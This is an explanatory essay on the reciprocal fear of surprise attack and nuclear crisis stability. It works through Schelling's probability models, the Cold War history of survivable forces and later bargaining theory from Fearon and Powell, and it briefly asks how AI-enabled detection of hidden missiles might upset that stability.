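# The reciprocal fear of surprise attack, crisis stability, and what AI could change

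## How the fear of being struck first can cause a war nobody wants

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack arises when each of two sides is tempted to attack because it fears that the other is tempted for the same reason. American strategists worked out the idea in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals that might not survive a surprise attack, and it has shaped nuclear policy and arms control ever since. Artificial intelligence could revive this danger if it helped one country find and destroy the weapons its rival relies on for retaliation, or if the rival merely believed it did.

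Schelling introduced the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. The householder can see that the burglar might think this, which gives him a reason to fire at once. The burglar can see that too, so each man could truthfully claim to be acting in self-defence.

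Schelling, an economist, saw the same problem in two business partners who could each run off with the firm's money and who each suspect the other of considering it. Both situations are dangerous because moving first brings an advantage. If both armed men could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by hurrying, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other would shoot first.

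Nuclear rivals can be in the same position as the householder. Each government may regard even a successful surprise attack as worse than no war. But if war is coming anyway, the side that fires first may destroy much of the other's arsenal before it can be used. Leaders may also have only minutes to judge an ambiguous warning. In these conditions, a temptation to strike first that is too small by itself to make either government attack could grow as each considers what the other must be thinking.

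### Why a vulnerable arsenal is dangerous

A first strike is a nuclear attack launched before the other side has attacked. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. An attacker would try to remove that ability through counterforce, which means attacking the enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities.

Strategists also distinguish two motives for striking first. A state attacks preemptively, like the householder who fires, because it believes the enemy is about to strike. It attacks preventively because it expects the enemy to be stronger later.

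Under President Eisenhower, official US policy ruled out preventive war, but the war plans depended on preemption. In the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Michael Gerson recounts that in 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Eisenhower on a study that recommended considering a deliberate war with the Soviet Union in the near future. Eisenhower rejected the idea. The air force had crowded as many as 130 aircraft onto some bomber bases, and 38 of the country's 45 storage sites for atomic weapons were on those bases. Eisenhower wanted the bombers in the air at the first notice of hostile action because they could be recalled, while an attack force that stayed on the ground "might never get off."

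His reasoning shows why powerful weapons that are easy to destroy are so dangerous. A country might keep all its missiles in the open, each able to wreck a city but unable to withstand a nearby explosion. Its rival could then remove the threat by striking first. The country's leaders know this, so in a crisis they have a reason to fire before they lose their missiles. The rival knows that too, so waiting looks riskier to both sides. If the same missiles were protected, both governments would be under much less pressure to strike first.

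For this reason Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which each side can still destroy the other after being struck first. He compared the first, unstable kind to a gunfight in a Western, where either man could kill the other but they would not necessarily both die. The number of weapons is therefore a poor measure of safety. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

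### How weapons survive

Engineers and military planners have found several ways to protect a retaliatory force:

- **Hardened silos** are underground launch tubes, reinforced to withstand blast. An aiming error of two or three miles hardly matters against a large city, as Schelling pointed out, but it can save a buried missile. The protection weakens as the attacker's accuracy improves.
- **Mobile launchers** are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, and they survive by moving and hiding.
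- **Missile submarines** survive by staying undetected at sea.
- **Aircraft on alert** either stay in the air or wait on the runway with crews and weapons ready. Those on the ground survive only if warning arrives in time.

Governments have accepted less capable weapons to get this protection. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports that every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both, even though mobile weapons have generally been less accurate and carried smaller payloads. In a crisis, sending launchers out of their garrisons makes them harder to hit, but a nervous rival may read the move as preparation for an attack, and dispersal can raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

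A state that doubts whether its weapons would survive can try to compensate by planning to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, wrote in a 1959 memorandum quoted by Gerson that leaders who wait for certainty may lose their missiles, but if they fire on false information, they start the war themselves. Burke proposed relying on missile submarines, which could ride out an attack and so give leaders time to think. He was competing with the air force for money at the time, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

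An accurate missile that can destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, whereas a weapon that can only hit cities does not, because firing it would not prevent retaliation. Schelling concluded that the United States should want Soviet forces, as well as its own, to be safe from attack. He supported research into detecting submarines because the other side would be doing it too, but hoped that neither would succeed. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, he recalled senators asking Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was developing forces that could survive an American attack. McNamara answered that Soviet leaders could not possibly think of attacking unless they believed themselves vulnerable.

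### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability means that, in a crisis, neither side has an incentive to strike first for fear of being struck. Arms-race stability means that neither side has an incentive to answer the other's forces by building up its own. "Strategic stability" usually covers both, although governments often use the phrase without defining it. A measure that improves one kind of stability can damage the other.

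Acton thinks that much Cold War writing understood crisis stability too narrowly. It concentrated on an all-out attack meant to disarm the enemy, although a frightened government might be more likely to fire a few nuclear weapons, hoping to scare its opponent into backing down. It also paid more attention to what analysts could easily measure, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy, than to bad advice, poor communication and panic. A state may now also worry that precise conventional weapons will destroy most of its nuclear missiles and that missile defences will stop the rest.

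Some critics reject the whole approach because they think wars begin over politics. One of them was Albert Wohlstetter, whose work in the 1950s had done much to establish the approach. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse objected that the concept of strategic stability treated misunderstanding of the other side's intentions as the primary motive for war. Acton replies that supporters of the concept never claimed this. In his account, a quarrel over something else brings two states close to war, and the fear of being struck then leads them into it.

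The fear of being struck first is easier to defend as something that makes an existing conflict more dangerous than as a cause of war by itself. Schelling did not always keep to this weaker claim. In 1960 he called the fear of coming second "perhaps the main incentive" for starting a total war by surprise. But the weaker claim is enough to make vulnerable weapons a serious problem. It also means that a change in weapons technology will be most dangerous between states that already have something to fight about.

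### Where the idea came from

American officials feared surprise attack before the theory was developed. They remembered Pearl Harbor, and by the early 1950s they worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Strategic Air Command's bombers, on which nuclear retaliation depended. In 1957 the government asked a panel, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. The panel's report of 7 November, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, went well beyond that question and gave protecting the bombers priority over fallout shelters. The panel wanted perhaps 500 aircraft ready to take off on warning. It also called for dispersed bases, blast shelters for bombers, hardened missile sites and faster work on the Polaris missile submarine.

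The panel overestimated the threat. The Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational intercontinental missiles in 1957, according to the foreword to the report's 1976 printing by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production. The foreword also credits the panel with overturning the assumption that the nuclear balance was inherently stable.

Most of this work concerned American vulnerability, but the danger also depended on how Soviet leaders would behave if they felt vulnerable. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko described this problem in April 1958, when he protested against American bombers flying armed over the Arctic. He said that meteors showed up on Soviet radar too, and that if Soviet bombers also took off at every false alarm, the two fleets might meet over the ice, and each would conclude that a real attack had begun.

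That same month Schelling completed the first version of a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the air force. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still become victims of it, with each one's fear adding to the other's. In November, Wohlstetter (1958) argued in a second RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that having nuclear weapons does not by itself deter anyone, because deterrence requires the ability to strike back after an attack.

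Wohlstetter's draft circulated among the officials preparing for an international conference on surprise attack in Geneva. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which began the American preparations that summer, had already concluded that inspection alone would give little protection, particularly against missiles. Its members thought an agreement should aim to make a surprise attack unrewarding. They wrote that "stability" depended heavily on how vulnerable a country's retaliatory forces were.

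Five Western and five Eastern countries met in Geneva on 10 November 1958. The American side wanted a technical discussion of inspection, while the Soviet side wanted disarmament measures, including a one-third cut in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The delegates adjourned on 18 December without an agreement. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a history of the administration's security policy, the meeting convinced the Western governments that future talks would have to consider disarmament as well. Gerson judges that the preparations mattered more than the meeting, because they made American experts think about both sides' fears at once.

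Historians disagree about who had the idea first. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, names Schelling, Wohlstetter and the strategist Bernard Brodie as candidates. Gerson gives no one sole credit. He notes that Brodie was already comparing vulnerable nuclear powers to gunfighters in 1954, and that Wohlstetter and Fred Hoffman warned that year in an internal RAND paper that vulnerable forces would make both sides "trigger-happy". Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, credits Schelling with introducing the concept of stability in his 1958 paper, and traces it to his training in Keynesian economics.

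Part of the dispute over who had the idea first is about what counts as the idea. People were making the basic observation by 1954, while Schelling turned it into an explicit theory. Early use of the word "stable" is poor evidence of who came first. In 1956 the physicist C. W. Sherwin used it for a world in which one's own cities and forces were safe and the enemy's were not, which is close to the opposite of what Schelling meant.

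### Evidence about a war that has not happened

No two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, and no state has used a nuclear weapon because it feared an imminent nuclear attack, so the theory has never been tested directly. The decades without nuclear war might mean that the balance was stable, that no leader came close to wanting a war, or that the world was lucky. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* draws a comparison with the First World War. Scholars still dispute that war's causes after going through millions of pages of documents, and it is harder to explain why a war never occurred.

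Western scholars also have gaps in their knowledge of the Soviet side. Gerson notes that American strategists of the late 1950s assumed, on little evidence, that Soviet leaders would reason about vulnerability the same way they did themselves. This assumption may have been right, but the relevant Soviet archives were still closed when Gerson wrote in 2013.

The case has to rest on several kinds of evidence because each leaves out something important. Formal models can show whether fear alone is enough to cause an attack, but only under stated assumptions about what the players want and know. Force calculations estimate how many weapons would survive, but not what a frightened president would believe about them. Weapons policy shows which dangers governments thought worth paying to reduce. Past wars and crises show how leaders acted under pressure, but there are few close cases, and most of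 the wars involved no nuclear weapons.

Engineering studies can test whether sensors and AI software can find a truck in a forest or a submarine in the ocean. Experiments and simulated crises can put people, or AI models, in the householder's place, but the participants face no real danger. So far there is little evidence beyond expert argument on whether a rival's lead in AI could itself provoke an attack.

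## Schelling's models: when fear alone is enough

In his 1958 paper, reprinted as chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling found that fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the danger if both players decide rationally and know the risks. The two sides' fears reinforced each other only when he gave each side an alarm system that could make mistakes.

### Suspicions about suspicions

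He began by writing one player's worries as a list of probabilities. P₁ is the chance that the other side really wants to attack. P₂ is the chance that the other side thinks I really want to, P₃ is the chance that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. If any one of these suspicions would be enough to set off an attack, the overall chance of one is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

With values of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, for example, the extra layers of suspicion raise the danger from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

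Schelling dropped this approach because nothing generates the later terms. Each is a separate guess, and a player can add terms only as long as he has the time and stamina. A useful model would start from a few numbers and derive each side's expectations from the other's.

### Why rational fears do not multiply

Two sides, North and South, each decide whether to attack without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one side.

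| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1 | −h |
| **Attack** | h | 0 |

Peace is worth 1, and a successful surprise attack is worth h. In Schelling's example h is 0.5, so a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much as peace.

Schelling assumed that both sides choose peace if they can see it is the best outcome for each of them, but that each side has some chance, P, of attacking when it should not. P could stand for an irrational leader, an accidental launch, or a government that secretly values a successful surprise more than the table shows. He also assumed that both sides know both values of P. Otherwise each would have to guess what the other guessed about it, and the endless list of suspicions would return.

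Suppose P is 0.2 for both sides and both choose to hold back. The chance that neither attacks by mistake is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each side is as likely to surprise the other by mistake as to be surprised, so those gains and losses cancel, and holding back is worth 0.64. Attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, because the attacker gains 0.5 unless the rival attacks at the same moment. Both sides therefore hold back.

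If P is 0.8 for both, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack and both get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

The unequal case is stranger. Suppose South has a 0.8 chance of a mistaken attack and North only 0.2.

| P for North | P for South | North: hold back / attack | South: hold back / attack | Result |
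|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.40 | Neither chooses to attack |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.10 | Both attack |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.14 / 0.10 | 0.46 / 0.40 | Both attack |

South is less reliable than North, but it would rather hold back as long as North does too. North has the original motive to strike, because waiting for South to make a mistake is too dangerous. South can work this out, so it attacks as well.

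A short calculation shows where a side changes its mind. If South attacks with probability P, North's value from holding back is (1 − P) − Ph. It enjoys peace if South keeps still and loses h if South does not. By attacking, North gets (1 − P)h. It therefore prefers to hold back when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h, which simplifies to **P < 1 − h**.

North can ignore its own chance of a mistaken attack, because its choice to hold back makes no difference if it attacks by mistake. If h, the value of a surprise attack, is 0.5, the limit on South's P is also 0.5. If h were 0.9, the limit would fall to 0.1.

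The formula is this simple because the victim loses exactly what the attacker gains. Schelling's more general rule is that a side should hold back as long as P/(1 − P) is smaller than the loss from attacking needlessly divided by the loss from failing to attack in time. Suppose that suffering a surprise attack were worth −2 instead of −0.5, with everything else unchanged. The two losses would be 0.5 and 2, and a side would attack once P passed 0.2. A government that expects to gain little from striking may therefore still have a reason to strike if waiting could be disastrous.

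Below the limit, mutual fear adds nothing to the chance of attack. With P at 0.2 on each side, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one side attacks, but only by error. Each side sees that the other's chance of error is too small to justify an attack, and that the other has reached the same conclusion. Above the limit, attack is certain. If North's P stays at 0.2 while South's rises from zero, the value of the game to North falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.25 as South's P reaches 0.5, and then drops at once to 0.

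Schelling tried letting the sides move in turn, with each turn standing for another round of "he thinks I think". The pattern stayed the same. If the total chance of error over the sequence takes a side past its limit, whoever moves first attacks immediately; otherwise, nobody chooses to attack at any turn. Small chances can add up over a long sequence, so a 10 per cent chance of error per turn comes to 47 per cent over six turns and 52 per cent over seven. Further rounds of suspicion matter only if they add opportunities for a mistake.

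This was not the rising scale of danger Schelling had set out to find, and he turned to a different kind of model. Wilson notes that several later scholars, including the political scientist Robert Jervis, summarised the paper as a study of the prisoner's dilemma without mentioning that Schelling abandoned that game halfway through.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that both sides will choose peace when it is best for both. Mutual attack is self-confirming too, because a side that feels sure its rival will attack gets 0 by attacking and −0.5 by waiting. Schelling excluded this kind of panic by assuming that each player trusts the other to see their common interest. The result depends just as much on the risks being public knowledge. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that a spiral can return among rational players when neither knows how aggressive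 the other is.

### How false alarms bring the spiral back

Frightened people may not decide this way. If each of two armed men gets more nervous as he watches the other, the chance of a shot rises on both sides without either man choosing to fire. Nervousness can therefore produce the spiral Schelling was looking for, but he wanted to know whether rational decision makers could produce it too.

A committee might become more likely to vote for an attack as its members perceive more danger, even though each member follows a fixed rule. Members may need different amounts of danger before they vote to attack, and absences may decide a close vote.

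Voting rules can also change how often a group makes a mistake. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) modelled a group of states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose that each of four members votes yes with probability 0.9 after a real attack and 0.1 after a false report. If one vote is enough, Aambø's formulas give almost certain retaliation after a real attack, but also a 34 per cent chance of retaliation after a false report. If three votes are needed, the figures are 95 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Requiring all four votes nearly eliminates retaliation after false reports, but leaves about a third of real attacks unanswered. These gains depend on the members judging independently, which Aambø considers highly unlikely in practice. Four governments that rely on the same faulty report will probably make the same mistake.

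Schelling then considered a single decision maker who relies on an imperfect alarm. An operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and start a war. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, a government that wants to miss fewer real attacks has to accept more false alarms.

In the model, R is the alarm's reliability, the chance that it detects a real attack in time to prevent surprise. B is the chance that a false alarm leads the alarm's owner to attack, and B rises with R. A is the chance of a mistaken attack from any other cause, so the total chance of a mistaken attack is P = A + B − AB.

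A surprise now works only if the victim's alarm fails, which happens with probability 1 − R. For two identical sides, the expected value of a surprise therefore falls from h to h(1 − R). The same comparison as before gives a new limit:

**P < 1 − h(1 − R)**

With h at 0.5 and no alarm, the limit is still 0.5. An alarm that catches 80 per cent of attacks (R = 0.8) raises it to 0.9. Alarms can even preserve peace between sides that value victory more than peace. If h is 1.5, both sides will attack when neither has an alarm, but with R at 0.8 they will hold back if P is below 0.7.

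But the alarm also raises P. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence. It is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Each side's adjustments to its alarm are sensible, but they raise the chance of war even though neither side decides to start one.

Schelling allowed for an exception. If the rival's alarm has become better at detecting a real attack as well as more prone to false alarms, a mistaken attack is less likely to surprise the rival and so leaves the attacker worse off. A side may then do better by making its own alarm less sensitive.

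Schelling gave no numbers for this model, but Wilson supplied some in an appendix. He set h at 0.4, left out other sources of mistake, and let the chance of a false alarm rise linearly from 0.4 for an alarm that detects nothing to 0.7 for one that detects everything. Wilson chose these values arbitrarily to draw a graph, and they are far too high to describe a real system.

Suppose both sides start with useless alarms, and each repeatedly chooses its best setting, assuming the other will keep its current one. Wilson's equations then give the following path.

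| Round | Share of attacks detected | Chance of mistaken attack, each side | Value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Resting point | 92% | 0.68 | 0.10 |

In the first round, each side expects the change to raise its value slightly, from 0.360 to 0.367, but because both make the change, each falls to 0.24. They end up with excellent alarms and a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake. Yet neither would choose to attack, because the limit on P at that point is about 0.97.

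A resting point of this kind is mathematically "stable", meaning that the probabilities return to it after a small disturbance, but they may still be dangerously high. Crisis stability is a separate property and corresponds to keeping P below its limit. Two governments could meet that condition and still be very likely to blunder into war.

Whether the process reaches a resting point depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose one side adds *a* percentage points to its own chance of attack for every point its rival adds, and the rival adds *b* points for every point the first side adds. A one-point disturbance then grows to 1/(1 − *ab*) points, a quantity economists call a multiplier. If each side responds with half a point, the disturbance grows to 1.33 points. If each responds with 0.9 of a point, it grows to 5.3. Once *ab* reaches 1, the process never settles.

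### Watching, guessing and bargaining

In this example, each side observes its rival's current level of alarm and reacts to it. This rule is shortsighted because each side expects the other's level to stay the same and repeatedly finds that it has changed.

Schelling also considered rivals who cannot see each other's settings. A foreign engineer may understand how a radar works without knowing how long its owner has told commanders to wait for certainty. Each side must then guess the other's setting when choosing its own. The point where the adjustment process settles is still an equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing its setting alone. So rivals who think further ahead may end up in the same bad position as those who merely react. There may also be several equilibria, in which case each side has to work out which one the other expects.

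They could do better by agreeing. If the two sides are identical and must have identical alarms, the value to each is (1 − P)². This is highest when there are no false alarms, so their best bargain is to have no warning systems. In Wilson's example, that would raise the value to each side from 0.10 to 0.36. Wilson points out that this advice contradicted the accepted view among RAND strategists that early warning was essential.

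The advice has exceptions even within the model. If h is greater than 1, sides without alarms will attack, so they have to tolerate some false alarms to keep the peace. A government that is much less likely than its rival to launch a deliberate attack may also prefer to keep some warning.

The larger difficulty is enforcement. Inspectors can check whether a radar exists, but not whether leaders will keep an agreement to react less quickly. If one side breaks it and the breach matters, the result is war, and it will be too late to enforce a penalty. A fair bargain might also depend on how likely each side is to attack without cause, but a government may find it politically hard to admit that there is any such chance. Baliga and Sjöström argue that talking cannot solve a problem that comes from faulty warning. Both sides may honestly say that they want peace and still mistake a seagull for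 a bomber.

### Helping a rival to feel safe

Rivals cannot easily promise to be patient, so Schelling looked for changes they could see, such as a country giving up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack.

Suppose P is 0.2 for North and 0.6 for South, with h at 0.5 and no alarms. North gets 0.12 by holding back and 0.20 by attacking, so it attacks. South anticipates this and attacks too, which leaves both with 0. Now suppose North becomes unable to surprise South. Attacking is then worth 0 to North and holding back is worth 0.08, so North holds back. South can safely do the same, so losing a military advantage leaves North better off.

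The same reasoning applies when surprise is merely less likely to work. If an attack achieves surprise with probability Q, and Q is the same for both sides, P must stay below 1 − Qh. With h at 0.5, cutting Q from 1 to 0.5 raises this limit from 0.5 to 0.75. But the rival must be able to see the change, or it will keep fearing the old capability.

A country might even pay to protect its enemy. Schelling returned to his distrustful business partners, imagining that each keeps a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

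When the two alarms differ, North's limit on South's P is

[1 − h(1 − R_S)] / [1 + h(R_S − R_N)],

where R_S and R_N are the reliabilities of South's and North's alarms. With h at 0.5 and no alarms, each side's limit is 0.5. Suppose North buys South an alarm that catches 80 per cent of attacks without adding false ones. South can then tolerate a chance of up to 0.83 that North attacks by mistake. North's own limit rises as well, to 0.64, because it would gain less by attacking South. If South's P were 0.6, North's gift would have removed North's own motive to strike.

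Schelling warned that a better alarm system, one that produces fewer false alarms at any given level of reliability, might still make both sides worse off. Wilson's example can illustrate this. Suppose the original technology is poor, so that the chance of a false alarm climbs from 0.4 to 1.0 as reliability goes from zero to perfect. Two sides that start with useless alarms will not make them more sensitive, because the added false alarms would outweigh the gain in reliability, and each side has a value of 0.36. If engineers then halve the extra false alarms that come with each gain in reliability, more sensitivity becomes worthwhile. Both sides add it, and each side's value falls from 0.36 to 0.10 along the path in the table.

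Third parties complicate these arrangements. Two watchmen patrolling the same dark building would both be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot, but the figure either one sees in the corridor might be a burglar. A government that fears several rivals likewise has less reason to relax its alarm for the sake of one. Schelling also cited the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns, who had studied how a third country might provoke a war between two others by staging an attack whose origin was unclear.

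Protecting weapons avoids much of the trade-off between missing an attack and reacting to a false alarm, because leaders no longer have to act on a warning within minutes. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote that warning and survivability can partly substitute for each other and compete for the same money. He thought the gain in survivability could justify keeping armed bombers in the air even if they crashed more often, because a country with some of its force safely airborne would be under less pressure to treat an accident as an attack.

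Schelling also saw a problem in ending an alert. If both countries have gone to high readiness after a scare, each is protected against surprise attack while it stays there. Whichever stands down first gives the other a chance to strike. He proposed working out in advance how the two could stand down together, perhaps with temporary inspections that neither would accept in normal times.

### The multiplier's origin in economics

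Followers of the economist John Maynard Keynes used the word "multiplier" for the way new investment raises national income by more than the sum invested. Wilson argues that Schelling took more than the word from them. Schelling had trained as a Keynesian at Berkeley and Harvard in the 1940s, and in his early work he studied whether pairs of economic quantities, such as national income and total demand, would settle down after a disturbance. To find out, he drew a curve for each and checked which crossed the other from below. The economist Paul Samuelson admired one of these graphs enough to name it the "Schelling diagram".

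In the paper on surprise attack, Schelling applied the same crossing test to two probabilities of attack, though he left out the graph. In 1946 he had called an economic model "explosive" if its multiplier was not finite, and in 1958 he used the same word for the spiral of alarms.

Wilson traces the shortsighted adjustment rule to an older model of two competing firms, in which each sets its output as if the other's will never change. Schelling's teacher William Fellner criticised that model in 1949, arguing that firms would notice their rivals kept responding and would stop believing the assumption. Governments that keep retuning their alarms would presumably also notice their rivals responding.

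The parallels are close enough to make Wilson's account of the technique convincing, although Schelling never acknowledged a connection, in print or to Wilson. Wilson also makes the larger claim that strategists adopted stability to justify policies they already favoured, and did not discover it. He has good evidence about Wohlstetter, who had proposed ways to protect bombers years before the word "stability" entered his speaking notes in May 1958, a month after Schelling's draft. Schelling's paper did not even distinguish a first strike from a second. He joined the two ideas later that year, after he arrived at RAND. The Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) reports the broader charge in Wilson's book *Strange Stability* that the scientists behind early arms control ended up protecting the existing order.

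But the case for secure weapons does not depend on the Keynesian part of the paper. The limit P < 1 − h comes from an ordinary comparison of expected gains and implies that peace is safer when a surprise attack achieves less. Secure weapons reduce h. Wohlstetter may have borrowed the word to promote an older policy, but the policy could still have been right.

### From the algebra to real arsenals

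Schelling's models prove that it is logically possible for two sides to end up at war even when both prefer peace, understand their position and calculate correctly. The models also show that, contrary to the popular story of a spiral, layers of suspicion are dangerous only when the underlying risk is already too high or when fear changes how readily each side reacts.

Nobody has measured h or P for a real pair of countries, so no one can use the formulas to calculate how close any crisis came to the limit. The models also leave out most of what governments do in a crisis, such as offering concessions or backing down. They omit the dispute that caused the crisis, and they assume that a successful surprise attack wins the war outright. Schelling treated P as a known number, although leaders may disagree widely about how likely their enemy is to attack.

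Schelling may have forgotten some of these limits. During the Berlin crisis of July 1961, he advised President Kennedy that if nuclear weapons were used at all, they should be used selectively, to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. Wilson infers that Schelling was confident because he believed a stable system would recover from a shock. If so, the mathematics did not justify his advice, because the stability test covers only small disturbances near a resting point, and a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would be a large one. Paul Nitze, a senior Defense Department official whom Gavin quotes, objected on more practical grounds that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, and sooner or later someone would decide to take the advantages of a first strike.

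The all-or-nothing result suggests that gradual improvements in a new technology such as AI could have a sudden effect. If P is 0.2 on both sides, raising the value of a surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.75 changes neither side's choice, but raising it to 0.85 makes both attack. Tools for finding hidden missiles could therefore improve for years without giving either government a reason to strike, until one further improvement did. An observer who saw no harm from the earlier advances could not infer that the next would be harmless.

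## Later game theory: bargaining, private information and the option to back down

In Schelling's model, the two sides can attack or hold back, but they cannot strike a deal or give way, and each knows how the other values every outcome. Later theorists relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and each time they reached a different answer about when fear alone leads to war.

### Why a fair deal may not hold

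The political scientist James Fearon began with the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two people can split $100 by agreement, or can each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he showed that there is likewise a settlement that both states prefer to war under three assumptions: they know there is some true probability that each would win, they do not enjoy gambling over the stakes, and they can divide whatever is in dispute or compensate each other for it. If rational states still fight under these conditions, something must have stopped them from finding a deal or from keeping it.

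A large advantage to striking first can stop two states from keeping a peaceful bargain that both prefer to war. Fearon imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Playing the game repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who is killed cannot punish the other for breaking his promise.

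To see how large the advantage must be, suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. War costs them c_A and c_B, and both sides know all these numbers. If A holds a share x in peacetime, it has no reason to attack as long as

x > p_f − c_A.

B holds 1 − x and would win a war that it started with probability 1 − p_s. It has no reason to attack as long as 1 − x > 1 − p_s − c_B, or

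x < p_s + c_B.

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if

**p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B.**

Let p_f be 0.7 and p_s be 0.3, so that whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If war brings each side losses worth 0.15 of the territory, each needs at least 0.55 of the territory for peace to be as good as a surprise attack. Those shares add up to more than the whole, so no division can satisfy both. An even split would still be better for both than a war they started at the same moment, which at even odds would be worth 0.35 to each, but either could gain by breaking the agreement and attacking first. If the losses are 0.25 each, each side needs only 0.45, and any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold.

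Fearon measured the costs of war relative to the value of what is in dispute, so the same physical damage counts for less when the stakes are higher. But the advantage of going first, p_f − p_s, can never exceed 1. If the two sides' combined costs are greater than the whole value of the stakes, there is always some division that both prefer to attacking, however large that advantage is. Nuclear retaliation would normally put the costs far above that level.

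A disarming strike could lower these costs again, because the formula uses the costs each side bears as the attacker. Suppose the first to strike wins with probability 0.9, and that war costs an attacker 0.1 if the victim cannot retaliate and 5 if it can. No division holds once each side's expected cost of attacking falls below 0.4, which happens when the chance of retaliation drops below about 6 per cent. If retaliation would cost 50, the chance must drop below 0.6 per cent, so an attacker has to be more confident of preventing it.

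These figures assume that each side can disarm the other. If only A can do so, and B would have a 50% chance of winning a war it started but would suffer damage of 5 from retaliation, a division holds as long as A gets more than 0.8. B has lost much of its bargaining power, but it has no reason to attack.

Fearon doubted that the extreme case, in which no division holds, explains many wars. European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer workable deals. In the example with costs of 0.25, A's share can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 if going first makes no difference to the odds of winning, but only from 0.45 to 0.55 if it does. A government that misjudges how much its rival will concede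 is more likely to propose a share outside the narrower range.

The secrecy that a surprise attack requires can also hinder a deal. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance of winning at fifty-fifty if its forces attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but explaining to Russia how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A state that had secretly learned to find its rival's hidden missiles would face the same difficulty, since the rival could respond to a demonstration by hiding them better.

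### When a state can give way

The political scientist Robert Powell questioned whether an advantage in striking first is enough to make a crisis unstable. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), he studied games in which striking first is an advantage but nobody attacks. The important difference from Schelling's game is that a frightened state can end the crisis by giving way.

Suppose that a government loses 10 by giving way, 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. If a concession reliably ends the crisis, the government will give way, because that is its smallest loss. Its rival can work this out, so it has no reason to fear an attack. Striking first is better than being struck first by 40, but this advantage doesn't affect the government's decision.

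The advantage of striking first begins to matter if war may come even after a concession. If the chance of that is q, the average loss from conceding is 10 + 90q, which exceeds the loss from striking first once q passes 0.56. Below that level the government should concede, even though it would rather strike than be struck.

In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Powell defined a large class of games between two nuclear powers in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero despite significant first-strike advantages. He used the term "threshold of inevitability" for how likely war must seem before a first strike is justified. When he extended the analysis to M powers, he found that the crisis is completely stable if this threshold is higher than (M − 1)/M, which is two thirds for three powers and four fifths for five.

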